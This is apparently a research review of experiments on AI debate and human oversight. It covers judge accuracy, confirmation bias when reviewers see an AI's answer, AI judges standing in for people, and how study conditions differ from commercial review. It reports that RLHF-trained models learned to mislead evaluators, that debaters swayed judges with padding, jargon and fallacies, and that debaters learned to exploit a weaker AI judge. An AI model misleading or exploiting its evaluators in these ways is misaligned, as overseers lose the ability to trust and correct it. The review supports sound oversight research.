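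In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. These numbers are small, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 26 percentage points.

This group also started with accuracy below 50%, which may have been bad luck. If so, the rise looks larger than it should. Two other groups read debates in the same way, then discussed them with other people or with AI models. Before the discussions, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points, plus or minus about five. That is probably a better estimate of the benefit, though judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

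Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on only ten topics, such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes. On every topic, the true position was that people had achieved the goal or were making progress towards it, so a judge who always assumed technological progress would have got nearly every question right. No outside experts checked the statements.

This makes it harder to interpret their test of whether the benefit carries over to new questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, with a plausible range of 49% to 67% for the second figure. The difference was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers, but the data fit no transfer about as well. Even a real effect might mean only that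 people had learned facts about the topic from the debate, such as that supersonic airliners once flew.

Consultancy, in which people hear from only one adviser, again did badly. The accuracy of the 80 people in this group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. A company that used these reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would be misled.

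Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. In 72 groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading it and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve among people who talked the case over for three to ten minutes, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Judges who know the AI's answer

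In practice, reviewers often know what the machine concluded before they start checking it. Recchia and colleagues recreated this in the two studies reported in *Confirmation Bias* by showing people answers from an AI that was right on 75% of the questions. Anyone who always agreed with the AI would therefore also have scored 75%.

In the first study, 192 Prolific participants each earned £18.16 for a session of about an hour. They answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and questioned the AI for around seven minutes on each. They were right 71% of the time (plausibly 68% to 74%), slightly less often than if they had copied the AI's answers without checking them. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This did not help overall, but it seemed to help when the AI was wrong.

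Participants in the second study had more time and much better pay. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 Upwork freelancers who had done well enough on a small trial version. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, aiming to spend 20 minutes researching each one online. They earned $17.50 a question, or over $50 an hour at that pace. The half who received the AI's suggestions for what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%.

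If everybody used the full 20 minutes, the checking took about 1,700 hours. On average, it added nothing to the AI's own accuracy. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers also scored 73%, though their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

More worryingly, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Good evidence should on average make people less sure of a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour whatever supports an existing belief. Misleading search results could also have contributed, since the AI may have been wrong on the same questions where easily available sources are wrong. Offering later recruits a bonus of $15 per right answer did not remove the effect.

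They also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who chatted with an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have been answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so it will become less useful as models improve.

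### Persuasive style

Training an AI on human approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that after such training, evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks.

Debate is supposed to counter this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether it does. They recruited 369 Prolific participants, all with perfect approval records. Each read one debate between two AIs about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Participants earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a right answer.

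In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to what the judge had read first. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The four tricks had similar effects, but none of the effects was significant on its own. Only 30% of judges who saw a trick correctly identified which side was using it. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

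The researchers kept only the versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average piece of jargon probably does less harm than the jargon they tested. But the selection is fairly realistic, because an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever had worked.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

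### AI models as stand-ins for people

Many recent papers on oversight use AI models as judges, mainly because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. At the $4.50 per decision that Liu and colleagues paid, 75,000 human decisions would cost about $340,000.

Researchers typically justify replacing human judges with AI only by reporting how well the AI's ratings agree with people's, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026). That agreement varies a great deal between tasks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect and 0 is none) between an AI judge and 50 people who rated how well AI systems had behaved. But they agreed on whether a conversation was a pass, borderline or a fail only 70% of the time. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably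 translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), where three researchers and an AI judge scored 60 examples, the correlation was just 0.34.

People also disagree with each other, so an AI judge can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), 43 people rated conversations with a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores differed from an AI judge's by 0.19 on average and from each other's by 0.20. By this measure, the AI judge was as good a substitute for a human rater as another person. But the AI judges agreed with each other more than people did, so a panel of them may be more likely to share a mistake.

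Agreement on ordinary ratings also doesn't show that people and AI models will react the same way to a debater trying to fool them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and raised GPT-5.2's from 84.8% to 90.4%. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given made-up human backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. These results give no simple rule for predicting human performance from that of an AI judge.

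Researchers can still learn useful things about debate itself from experiments with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for the finding that debate helped an AI judge only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experiments on an AI judge are also more relevant than experiments on people if a developer plans to use that judge in training.

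AI judges don't get bored late in a shift, hurry to earn more, or worry about losing their jobs, so experiments without people can't measure how much those things matter. These experiments also can't show whether tricks learned against an AI judge would work on a person. In a 2026 training experiment that Carro and colleagues describe, debaters helped a weaker AI judge become more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit it.

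Kim suggests having AI rate every case and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the AI is poor at predicting those ratings. This would cost much less than having people rate everything, and would still show where AI and human ratings differ.

### Participants and working reviewers

The people in these experiments worked under better conditions than many commercial reviewers do.

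| | Experiments | Commercial review |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Roughly $14 to $50 an hour | $14 to $21 for many of Google's raters, over $50 for some OpenAI assignments |
| **Selection** | Often a good record or a trial task, with careless participants removed | Varies by employer and contractor |
| **Time per case** | 90 seconds to 20 minutes | Under two minutes for a Facebook moderator in 2020, by a rough estimate, and 10 to 15 minutes for some of Google's raters |
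| **Cases per person** | One to several dozen | Dozens a day for some raters, hundreds for a moderator |
| **Share of wrong or harmful cases** | A quarter to a half | Often far lower, depending on the filter |

Excluding careless participants makes people look like better judges in experiments than they would be in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast. A company can exclude careless reviewers only if it runs similar checks, and by then it may already have acted on their verdicts. Careful recruitment also doesn't guarantee that the person recruited does the work. In the Upwork study, at least one freelancer passed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed.

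The biggest difference between these experiments and real oversight is probably how rare harmful cases are. Suppose a reviewer matched the 88% accuracy that people reached in Khan and colleagues' debates, on harmful and harmless cases alike. In a queue of 1,000 cases with 10 harmful ones, they would catch about 9 and wrongly object to about 119. People also tend to miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare, and wrong answers weren't rare enough in any of these experiments to show whether debate would prevent that.

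A judge who knows that exactly one of two answers is right also has an easier task than someone reading a single transcript, because finding a flaw in one answer shows that the other is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research checks whether judges reach the right verdict and pays far less attention to whether they found the real error. They describe earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, a task closer to what a reviewer does.

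In one small experiment, people were very bad at judging AI output without a second answer to compare it with. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI had actually followed its instructions. The majority vote missed all 15 responses in which the AI had followed them. The volunteers' agreement with each other scored 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The author deliberately made the task hard, but reviewers face the same difficulty when they see an agent's description of its work without a record of its actions.

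People grow more confident in an AI's wrong answer as they check it, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to commercial review. The Upwork freelancers had 20 minutes per question and good pay, and reviewers with less time and lower pay are unlikely to resist the effect better. Expertise might help, because a moderator who has applied the same rules for years knows them far better than the freelancers knew Lojban.

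Liu and colleagues' result matters wherever reviewers read an AI's arguments or summaries. Their participants saw only one debate each, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to recognise padding and jargon after reading hundreds of cases, or just stop noticing them.

Debate seems most likely to help reviewers who don't have time to read everything, if a debater can direct them to the passage that matters. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and nobody in these experiments judged debates for eight hours a day. The Mechanical Turk workers, whose pay and time limits were closest to those of many commercial reviewers, gained nothing from the arguments, but the two writers couldn't respond to each other.
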